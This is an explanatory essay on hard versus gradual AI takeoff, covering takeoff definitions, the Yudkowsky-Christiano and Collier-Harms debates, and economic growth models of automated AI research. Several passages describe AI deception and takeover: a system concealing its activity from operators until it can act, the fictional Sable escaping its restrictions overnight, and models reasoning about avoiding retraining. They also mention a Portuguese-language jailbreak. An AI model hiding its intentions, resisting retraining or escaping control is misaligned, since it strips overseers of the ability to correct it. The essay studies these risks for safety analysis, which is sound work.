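# Hard takeoff, gradual takeoff, and whether a superintelligence would keep human biases

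## Background: takeoff, superintelligence and models trained on human data

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Researchers disagree about whether takeoff would happen in one sudden step or gradually, through many intermediate systems that people would use and study along the way. They also disagree about what the resulting superintelligence would be like. Today's AI models learn mostly from human writing and ratings, and they absorb human errors along with human knowledge. Whether a far more capable successor would still make those errors is an open question.

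### Where takeoff starts and ends

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people at almost everything, from creative scientific work to good judgement and dealing with others. A system that could prove theorems better than any living mathematician but negotiated poorly would not qualify. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. Although they can do things no individual can, he did not regard them as intellects, and they do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. He left open what a superintelligence would physically consist of and whether it would be conscious.

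The start of a takeoff is hard to date because AI systems do not improve evenly. A model can beat experts at programming while it trails ordinary office workers at some other job, so there may be no particular day on which "human-level" AI arrives. The end point also depends on the definition used. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists the milestones on his curve. After human level comes "crossover", when most of the input to further improvement comes from the AI itself, followed by a single system as capable as all of human civilisation, and then "strong superintelligence". Someone who counts takeoff as complete when the first system beats the best individuals will report a shorter takeoff than Bostrom would from the same events.

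These choices about how to measure takeoff can make more difference than the disagreement itself. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that takeoff would be very rapid. According to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thought it could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring.

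### Two ways to call a takeoff fast

Bostrom's book classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries, which leaves takeoffs of a few weeks unclassified. Duration matters because it limits how governments can respond. A government has time to set up an agency and reform it if it fails when a takeoff lasts decades, but can do almost nothing in a weekend. The glossary of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, defines a "hard" takeoff as one lasting minutes to months and a "soft" one as lasting years or decades, so a six-month takeoff is hard by that definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

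In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test for takeoff speed based on world economic output rather than intelligence. He calls takeoff slow if output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives the current doubling time as about 25 years, or growth of a little under 3% a year. By comparison, a slow takeoff would include four years of growth averaging about 19% a year before the first year of 100% growth.

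Even this "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre for AI Safety, cites Christiano's comparison to an Industrial Revolution that happens ten to a hundred times faster. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that people hear "slow" and conclude that advanced AI must be a long way off. The speed of a takeoff is separate from how long it takes for powerful AI to exist, which is usually discussed under "timelines", so a slow takeoff could begin next year.

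Bostrom classifies takeoffs by their duration and Christiano by the shape of the growth curve, so the same takeoff can be classified differently. Suppose world output doubles over four years and then doubles again in one, with superintelligence arriving at the end of the fifth year. This takeoff is moderate under Bostrom's classes and slow under Christiano's test.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of past world output for doublings that were not preceded by another doubling at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It probably also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, having never before doubled in 24,000 years or less, although the records for that period are sparse. This earlier doubling roughly coincides with the beginning of agriculture.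 It took 6,000 years, far longer than even a slow takeoff on Bostrom's scale, yet it counts as a fast takeoff under Christiano's rule.

Economic output can also jump suddenly even when AI capability improves slowly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI improves steadily for years while remaining a tiny part of the economy, then becomes a large part just as it reaches the transformative level.

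A reply to *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a numerical example. It assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a single year when AI output grows from one to three times human output, which raises the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total had grown from about 1 to 2 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output makes this a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow because world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

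The result of Christiano's test depends on how fast AI output grows. If human output holds steady and AI output multiplies by *g* each year, where *g* is more than 2, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output reaches 1/(*g* − 2) of human output. At *g* = 10, that is one eighth. AI would have added only about an eighth to the world economy in the four years before, so no four-year doubling would have taken place. The reply puts the dividing line at roughly a tripling per year, with a slow takeoff below it and a fast one above it.

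Yudkowsky objects instead that law and custom may keep useful AI out of the economy. Governments could still be keeping capable self-driving cars off the roads when an AI becomes able to overpower everyone. An AI might also conceal what it can do. In either case, people would get no warning from economic output. The test also gives no result if world output never doubles in a year, whether because AI falls short of expectations or because it kills people first.

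### Speed, continuity and choice

Part of the confusion comes from conflating the speed of a takeoff with its continuity, which can vary separately. CeSIA's chapter distinguishes the two and treats continuity as a measure of surprise. Progress is continuous if it follows a trend that people could have extrapolated, and discontinuous if it breaks from that trend. Nuclear weapons broke from the trend in explosive power, while computer processors mostly improved along theirs.

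Rapid progress can be continuous. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the example of generative adversarial networks, an early family of image-generating programs. Each paper made minor improvements to the previous one and used more computing power. No single step was startling, but together they advanced the field a long way in a short time.

Whether takeoff is continuous also depends on what one plots. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. The growth rate is constant, but somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal in the year the IQ goes from 5 to 15, while society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

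Continuity helps safety because people can learn about stronger systems by testing weaker ones. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, which developers find and then patch in the next version. But smooth progress doesn't help if capabilities double every hour, because nobody has time to run the tests. The terms "hard" and "gradual" are therefore most useful when they describe whether people can learn and respond. A hard takeoff is so sudden that people cannot learn from intermediate systems or respond before it ends. A gradual takeoff passes through intermediate systems that people use and study, though it may still happen quickly.

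A decision-contingent takeoff is one whose speed and result depend on choices that could realistically go differently. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) divides the wait for deployment into two parts: the time until the technology is ready, and any deliberate pause between then and its release at scale. He thinks technical difficulty and competition largely determine the first, but company leaders or policymakers might be able to choose the second in some scenarios. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has proposed slowing research so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

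A takeoff can be gradual without being decision-contingent. If every developer expects its rivals to keep going regardless, there might be ten years of intermediate systems and plenty of warnings, but no one able to act on them. Whether a takeoff fits the definition depends heavily on the word "realistically", and people who agree about the technology can still disagree about politics.

### How developers make a present-day model

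The models discussed here are large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the model in several stages.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer gathers trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code, most of it by human authors, and cuts it into short fragments called tokens. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The program then slightly changes all the network's adjustable numbers in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network predicts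 human text very well, which requires much knowledge about the world and about how people write.

A model at this stage continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may answer or produce four more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Training also doesn't particularly favor true sentences over popular false ones, because the penalty depends only on what people wrote.

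Preference training turns the language model into one that answers questions. Developers usually begin by showing the model examples of good replies. Then human raters, or models that imitate them, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a second network that scores answers. In the standard method, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead for A gives about 88%. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores, generally with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Because the score estimates what raters approve of, the model will learn a confident tone if raters reliably favour one.

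Training on checkable answers takes human opinion out of the scoring. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program compares each mathematics answer with the known solution or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failures less likely. People still choose the problems and write the checks, and the model still starts from what it learned in pretraining. The method also works only where a program can verify the answer, which excludes questions such as whether a treaty is wise or a performance review is fair.

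Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, come largely from this last kind of training. Developers do not have to script those steps. Because the reward depends on the final result, any habit that raises the success rate, such as rechecking a sum or abandoning a stalled approach, tends to become more common. Developers mix and repeat the later stages, and the order differs from company to company.

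### Why the two questions meet

One question is whether takeoff would happen in one step or many. The other is whether a system trained on human data would lose its human-derived biases as it became more capable. A model has a human-derived bias if training on human text or human ratings makes it depart systematically from a stated standard of good judgement.

Nobody can examine a superintelligence before it exists, so all the direct evidence about bias in AI comes from weaker models. That evidence is useful to the extent that biases carry over from one system to the next. If the next ten generations all begin with pretraining on human text, a reasonable first guess is that they will share the biases of today's models. That guess becomes much weaker if some generation learns mainly from checkable problems or its own experiments. Bostrom makes a similar point about safety research in general.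 Researchers can study precursors of the decisive system before it exists, but their tests are limited because they do not know the exact algorithms and architecture it will use.

The number of steps also affects the biases. In a gradual takeoff, developers can find a bias in each generation and train it out, but they can also pass it on, for instance by letting the old model grade the new one's answers. In a hard takeoff, they don't get these chances. Their only evidence may be the last system that people managed to study, and they would have to assume that a far more capable system resembles it.

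## The argument that takeoff would be sudden and leave one chance

The argument for a hard takeoff with a single chance to get it right has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. Each gain in their ability helps produce the next gain.
3. The passage from human ability to far beyond it outruns anything people could do in response.
4. What people learned from weaker systems does not suffice for the stronger one.
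5. So people get one attempt at making a superintelligence safe.

An intelligence explosion, informally called "foom", happens when AI systems speed up AI progress by improving their successors. The argument took shape over about sixty years, and some parts have held up better than others. Much of the recent dispute is about whether the conclusion requires an explosion.

### Machines that design machines

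The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core of the argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", after which people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought this could end in utopia or in extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

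A few years later, he put the argument more formally in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), usually dated to 1965. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Its best-known passage, which appears in organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many quotations omit but Gizmodo includes. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth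 century.

Good's forecast was wrong. His deduction is sound, but it doesn't establish how big the gains would be. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never passes 20 points. The speed of a real self-improvement loop would have to be measured. Good also started from a machine that already beats everyone at everything, so his reasoning covers only what happens after such a machine exists, while most of the later debate has been about what happens before.

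### Could one project leave the rest behind?

In 2008, Robin Hanson thought AI would arrive as the Industrial Revolution did, through many inventions by many people, with no single moment of arrival. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from their debate.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another. Tool A helps make a better B, B a better C, and C a better A. The company plans to run this cycle in private until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He argued that such loops are common and usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in all of history that had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

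Hanson also gave a real example, the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he went on to lead a skilled team that tried it. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. Their tools had not made them radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped them much, because most tools need thousands of small insights to work well, and those usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

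Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure to weak feedback. He thought the key factor was how quickly the output of the process becomes an input to it. Engelbart's programmers got better tools but kept the same brains, whereas an AI that improves its own design changes the system doing the design work.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives an example Yudkowsky used elsewhere. Engineers have taken about a year and a half to double the number of transistors on a chip. If minds that think a million times faster than people took over the work, they would do a year and a half of thinking in 47 seconds, so there is no obvious reason for the doubling time to stay the same. This is a good argument against assuming that old growth rates would continue after such a change in who does the research. It is much weaker support for any particular new rate, because chips also need factories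 and experiments, which would soon become the bottleneck.

Hanson also thought one competitor is more likely to get far ahead of the others when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when early wins bring in resources for later ones, and when rivals can't see what the leader is doing. Leaked information and shared standards narrow the lead. The earliest innovations in life were winner-take-all, since our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

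Yudkowsky accepted nearly all of these factors but disagreed about how they would combine. Even if Hanson was right about them, leaks would only keep AI projects level with one another, so several systems could take off together and leave everyone else behind.

### Weaker versions first

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) made a case for gradual takeoff that still frames the debate. He argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will make the worse version first. A slightly worse superintelligence would speed up growth almost as much and confer almost as much military power, so superintelligence would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. By the same reasoning, he argued, AI will help a little with improving AI, then become mediocre at it, before it becomes great at it. He still gave a fast takeoff about a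 one in three chance.

In a transcript from Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky, responding to the essay, grants that there will be precursors, just as there was an almost critical nuclear reactor an hour before the first critical one. But he rejects the inference that nearly the same technology will have nearly the same effect. By his account, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo contained little that was new, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. He also asks which cryptocurrency, a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, implying that there was none.

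He argues that regulation could keep weaker AI out of the economy, and he also doubts that people would use a warning if they got one. Covid came in fairly predictable waves, but regulators kept to their usual pace.

Christiano responds to the AlphaGo example that such surprises happen in fields where few people are trying. Once hundreds of billions of dollars go into a field, somebody will usually have built an intermediate version. AI investment has since grown to about that scale, so his condition now holds.

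Yudkowsky compares the self-improvement loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. The outcome depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons each one produces in the next generation. At 0.999, one neutron leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out. At 1.001, the population is about 22,000 times its starting size after 10,000 generations and still growing. A tiny difference in design determines whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing, so by analogy a mediocre self-improver might precede a great one by days.

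*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* questions whether the nuclear comparison fits. Discoveries mostly don't get lost the way neutrons do, so any AI that can keep improving itself is already "critical" in some sense, however slowly it improves. AI has also been contributing to AI research since programmers began using it to write code. In an ordinary laboratory, interns can do much of the work while a professor solves the hardest problems, and there's no clear reason why AI couldn't move through the same range of usefulness. Yudkowsky's argument requires that there be almost no steps within that range, or that AI cross it in hours or days. Both are possible, but each would need its own evidence.

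### The jump from apes to humans

His best evidence for such a gap is human evolution. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer primate, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. If AI follows the same pattern, one more routine increase in size could have a far larger effect than the previous ones.

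Christiano replies that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and bred. Skill with technology did little for either, so easy improvements in that skill could go unused for millions of years. The essay compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to have a sales department. When it finally hires one, its sales jump overnight, but only because it had made a very strange oversight. AI companies, by contrast, constantly look for ways to make their systems more useful and will take any easy gain they find.

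Yudkowsky replies that natural selection did not select humans for nuclear engineering either. It shaped human brains for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, and the same brains turned out to be able to build nuclear plants. So at least one fairly small change opens up many abilities at once. AI developers might find another like it before their weaker products have had time to transform the economy.

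This shows that large jumps can happen, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI will make one, partly because it is unclear what caused the human jump. *New report*, Yudkowsky's outline of his 2013 paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, lists as a problem to work on how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from individual humans being smarter and how much from a one-time gain. If the gain was mostly the ability to build on other people's knowledge, language models may already have had their version of it, since they start out with much of what people have written down.

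The human and chimpanzee lines separated about seven million years ago, which is a long time by human standards. But if we scale the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian to the history of AI since 1955, seven million years becomes about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the world economy, so a transition that quick would count as fast on Christiano's test. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced" and gives the whole analogy little weight. That seems right, since people can choose analogies to support either view, such as ships or chess programs for slow progress and the atomic bomb for fast progress.

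Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find anything to bet on when they debated directly, because their predictions looked the same until the end. Christiano expected steady growth, and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until everyone suddenly died. They eventually bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought an early win was somewhat more likely than Christiano did, and he won. The result counts slightly in his favour, though a faster trend in mathematics is still compatible with a gradual takeoff.

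### Is early work irrelevant or insufficient?

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods anything like today's. One of their reasons is that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test".

In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that this conclusion needs a premise the book does not defend. Engineers normally solve hard problems by failing and trying again. They lose that option here only if today's AI systems are so unlike a superintelligence that studying them teaches nothing, which would require a fast takeoff or some other radical break. Fast takeoff gets two sentences in the book's introduction. Collier thinks that if progress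 is continuous, even fairly quick, people get more than one chance.

She also pointed out that Yudkowsky once predicted AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and that it has spent years there. This is a fair point against his old forecast, but a weaker one against a jump that might come later, beyond the human range.

Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of the review by saying that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. Collier was not persuaded. She wrote that without a discontinuity, it is very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

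Max Harms, who also works at MIRI, defended the book at more length in a rebuttal to Clara Collier. He points out that the AI in the book's central story cannot improve itself much until after it has taken control. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way on purpose, to show that their argument didn't need an intelligence explosion. Harms also thinks Collier misread them as saying that present-day research is irrelevant to superintelligence. In his reading, they consider it insufficient, because the problem is so hard that people could make real progress for a decade and still fall short.

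He compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers discover late, leaving time for only one launch. Decades of spaceflight would be highly relevant to that launch, but there would still be only one chance.

Showing that early work is irrelevant would require a nearly complete break between today's systems and the dangerous one, while showing that it's insufficient requires only a difference large enough to defeat a safeguard. This has already happened on a small scale. Companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but in 2024 users could still get the same models to comply by asking in Portuguese, because the safeguard covered less than its makers had supposed.

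But "insufficient" is also harder to be sure about. Being certain of it requires knowing a good deal about how much people would learn from ten more years of increasingly capable systems, some of them able to help with the research.

Collier answered Harms in the comments and withdrew part of her objection. She had drafted finer distinctions between fast takeoff, intelligence explosion and discontinuity but published the most extreme wording, which she agreed was inaccurate. She still argued that the book's scenario needs a radical break between the first dangerous system and the ones before it, whatever its authors intended. In the story, engineers leave an AI called Sable to think overnight for sixteen hours, during which it finds a way past its restrictions and starts planning its escape.

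Another commenter disputed this reading, pointing out that Sable's engineers had made three technical advances, about as many as separate one real generation of models from the next, and that the book mentions models as early as 2024 that had reasoned about how to avoid retraining. In the commenter's view, Sable has more of the same abilities and finally has enough of them to succeed. Collier made the best point in the exchange by asking why, if Sable only does more of what earlier models did, the lessons from those models wouldn't help to contain it. The commenter answered that safeguards have failed many times before because the problem is hard, even for very able people. That's a good reason to expect more failures, but it doesn't show that failure is inevitable, since, as Collier noted, other safeguards have worked.

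By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer than the review and the rebuttal suggest. Collier accepts that the case for catastrophe may be plausible without a discontinuity, but objects to the claim that catastrophe is certain. Harms agrees that the book does not show it to be certain. He adds that, as he understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares both think a better-prepared civilisation could one day build a safe superintelligence.

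### One attempt without a sudden takeoff

Suppose progress is perfectly smooth. Each generation of AI is slightly more capable than the last, and developers find and fix its faults before they train the next one. Sooner or later they may still build a system so capable that nobody could stop it if it turned against people. They could recover from any earlier failure but not from that one, and all their practice would have been with systems that people could still stop.

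A commenter on Harms's post calls this a "sufficiently critical try". A try is critical in this sense if people would lose control should the system turn out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. This doesn't depend on speed, so the conclusion can be true even if the third premise on the list, that takeoff outruns any response, is false. The conclusion requires only an irreversible step. A gradual takeoff still leaves one such attempt, but it improves the chance that the attempt succeeds.

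How much it improves that chance depends on how well lessons from before the step apply after it. Yudkowsky gives one reason for pessimism in his answer to Christiano. An AI that can hide 95% of what it's doing from its operators has good reason to behave, because they would catch it, but it loses that reason once it's sure it can hide everything. Its ability to hide things might improve quite smoothly, but its behaviour could still change all at once, and the operators would get no warning from their records of its earlier good behaviour.

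The risk also depends on when AI systems start working against people. If they start while they're still weak, developers can study the problem and test remedies at little risk. If they start only long after they have overtaken human experts, very capable systems can help with safety research while they still cooperate. The bad case is that systems gain the motive and the power to act on it at the same time, or hide the motive until they have the power. A fast takeoff makes this more likely because everything happens in less time, but nobody has shown that motive and power must arrive together in a slow takeoff.

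Some gradualists deny that there would be a critical try. One commenter compares AI to genetic engineering. If each generation of engineered people were a little healthier and cleverer than the last, they might eventually hold most positions of power, but there would be no single day when someone created "the superhuman" and it took over. AI systems could likewise take on more control in successive waves, and people could correct faults along the way.

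A gradual takeoff would remove the single dramatic test, but it would not guarantee that people could always turn back. Another commenter argues that the point of no return may come well before anything that looks like a takeover. Dependence on AI can build up without any clear warning. For example, a large share of stock market value already depends on AI, and this has become an argument against stopping its development, which it was not five years earlier.

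Collier objects instead that no fixed level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success also depends on conditions in the world. The biologists she has spoken to doubt that an AI could design the weapons in these scenarios without a long series of real experiments. She expects a wide range of ability in which AI outperforms human experts but still can't overpower humanity, and what happens in that range depends partly on how people respond. On this view, better defences could raise the level of capability at which the irreversible step comes, and giving AI systems more control over weapons or infrastructure would lower it.

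A gradual takeoff could also contain several such steps. If developers release ten systems that nobody could stop, and each has an independent 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is about 60%. The odds would be better if the first safe one helped check the rest.

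## How fast the self-improvement loop could run

I. J. Good's argument leaves open how much each redesigned machine improves on the one before. In a model economists use to study research, a self-improvement loop speeds up if extra AI researchers increase the rate of progress by more than the growing difficulty of the work reduces it.

### The standard growth model

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured roughly by how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power, or compute. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a formula for technological progress in general, which several researchers now apply to AI:

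d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

The left side is the speed at which *A* improves, and δ is a constant. The number λ measures the returns to added researchers. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed. At λ = 0.5, it raises the speed by only about 41%, because researchers duplicate work or wait for one another. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a team of fixed size raises *A* by the same percentage every year. At higher values of β, the same team's percentage gains shrink as *A* rises, because it has already found the easy ideas.

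While humans do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. But suppose AI does all of it. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so labour equals compute, *C*, times *A*. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If compute stays fixed, everything in front of *A* is constant, so the course of the loop depends on the exponent 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of *A* multiplies its percentage growth rate by 2^(λ − β).

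Suppose the first doubling of *A* takes a year. With an exponent of 0.5, the second takes about 1.4 years and the third takes two, so *A* keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. With an exponent of exactly 1, every doubling takes a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. With an exponent of 1.5, the second doubling takes about 0.71 years and the third takes half a year. Even infinitely many doublings would take only about 3.4 years in total, so *A* would pass every finite value before then. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or a vertical asymptote.

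The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects *A* to become infinite. The model would stop fitting at some point, perhaps after *A* had grown by many orders of magnitude. He also points out that the model describes an explosion of labour, in which the number of AI researchers grows while their ability stays the same. It does not directly cover what happens if each researcher also gets smarter.

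### Estimates of the returns to research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation but reports a different number, the "returns to research effort" *r*, which is λ divided by β. *r* exceeds 1 exactly when the exponent does, so either is enough to tell whether a fully automated loop would accelerate, but the exponent is needed to tell how sharply. If λ = 2 and β = 1, *r* is 2 and the growth rate doubles every time *A* doubles. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, *r* is still 2, but the growth rate rises by only 23% each time *A* doubles. Confusingly, Ord uses *r* for the exponent itself.

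The estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on come from Ho and Whitfill, who fitted the model to historical data from three subfields of AI research. Their central values of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and so an exponent of 1.39. (Dividing the average λ by the average β gives an *r* of 1.39 as well, but only because β is so close to 1.)

With that exponent, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that software improvements now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Once AI does all the research, which it does not yet do, nine more doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at the present pace would take about five weeks.

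The λ estimate of 1.40 may be too high. It implies that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord takes λ to be at most 1 because added researchers get in one another's way. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the exponent would be 0.99 and the loop would slow down very slightly. That probably lowers the exponent too much, because both numbers were estimated from the same data and a lower λ would likely come with a lower β. But even if *r* stays at 1.39, setting λ to 1 lowers the exponent to about 1.28, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months.

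The ranges around these estimates are also wide. The 90% intervals for *r* in the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting people who published papers in a field, which could bias the estimate in either direction. More worryingly, compute grew quickly over the same period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers. Those gains would disappear in a loop with fixed compute. However, most estimates could be too low because they leave out improvements made after pretraining, which have been large.

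Overall, this is weak evidence that a fully automated loop would accelerate, and much weaker evidence about the rate. Economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether the models hold when research labour grows a hundredfold in a year or two.

### What happens when each round takes time

The equation above treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain went straight back into research. In practice, someone has to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of the gains.

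He reasons that if every round takes at least three months, at most 16 rounds fit into four years. Each round adds a finite amount to *A*, however large, so *A* is still finite at the end. *A* could reach infinity by a fixed date only if the loop completed infinitely many rounds before then.

Ord proved that *A* has a vertical asymptote if and only if the times the rounds take, *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on, add up to a finite total and *A* grows without limit from round to round. Rounds that take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years. Rounds that take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum eventually passes any number.

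Larger gains per round can't produce an asymptote if the rounds shorten too slowly. Ord describes a loop that multiplies *A* by 2^*A* each round, with the *n*th round taking 1/*n* of a year. *A* grows extremely fast, but there is no asymptote. A loop that adds only 1/*n* to *A* in the *n*th round does reach one if that round takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a more concrete example in 1985. Suppose AI does the research that doubles computer speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so they finish the second doubling in one year and the third in half a year. The total approaches four years, and the model blows up at year 4. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because building and testing the new machines takes at least that long:

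| Time | Growth with no floor | Growth with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Year 3 | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| Year 3.5 | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| Year 3.75 | 16-fold | 16-fold |
| Year 4 | beyond any finite number | 32-fold |
| Year 5 | undefined | 512-fold |

The two versions are identical until year 3.75. After that, the version with a floor grows exponentially, doubling every three months and so increasing 16-fold each year.

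A minimum time per round slows progress less if each round brings a larger gain than the last. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved that if research always uses AI software from some fixed time earlier, the software can't improve infinitely in a finite time. With a three-month delay and the central estimates from Chan and colleagues, the logarithm of *A* still doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run. Software 100 times as good as at the start would then be 10,000 times as good 6.4 months later, and 100 million times as good 6.4 months after that.

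Ord thinks there is very likely a floor on how little time the self-improvement loop can take. Some of the loops that improve AI take decades, such as inventing a new way to print circuits on chips. Better pretraining takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, but if the underlying model stays the same, the agent will soon run out of useful changes to make. So the fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and the slow ones limit the overall speed. He expects growth to accelerate as AI takes over the work, settle at a faster exponential rate, and finally level off.

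A more intelligent AI can waste fewer experiments, but it still has to wait for the useful ones to finish, which sets a minimum time for improvement. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for improvements by testing hypotheses. An agent that always chose the best available test needed 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and 902 when each test took 100, though the two simulated problems also differed a little in other ways. AI research happens mostly on computers, where many tests are quick, so its minimum time is probably lower than that of biology or chip-making.

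### What could slow the loop

A shortage of researchers probably wouldn't slow the loop. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a day. If AI reached expert level at today's running costs, those tokens could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

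These researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments. The little data available suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion if useful experiments need to grow in step with the largest training runs. Whether they do seems to me the most important unknown, because more labour would not directly remove the need for larger experiments. Results from a small experiment may not hold for a much larger model, but researchers already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and AI could help improve these predictions.

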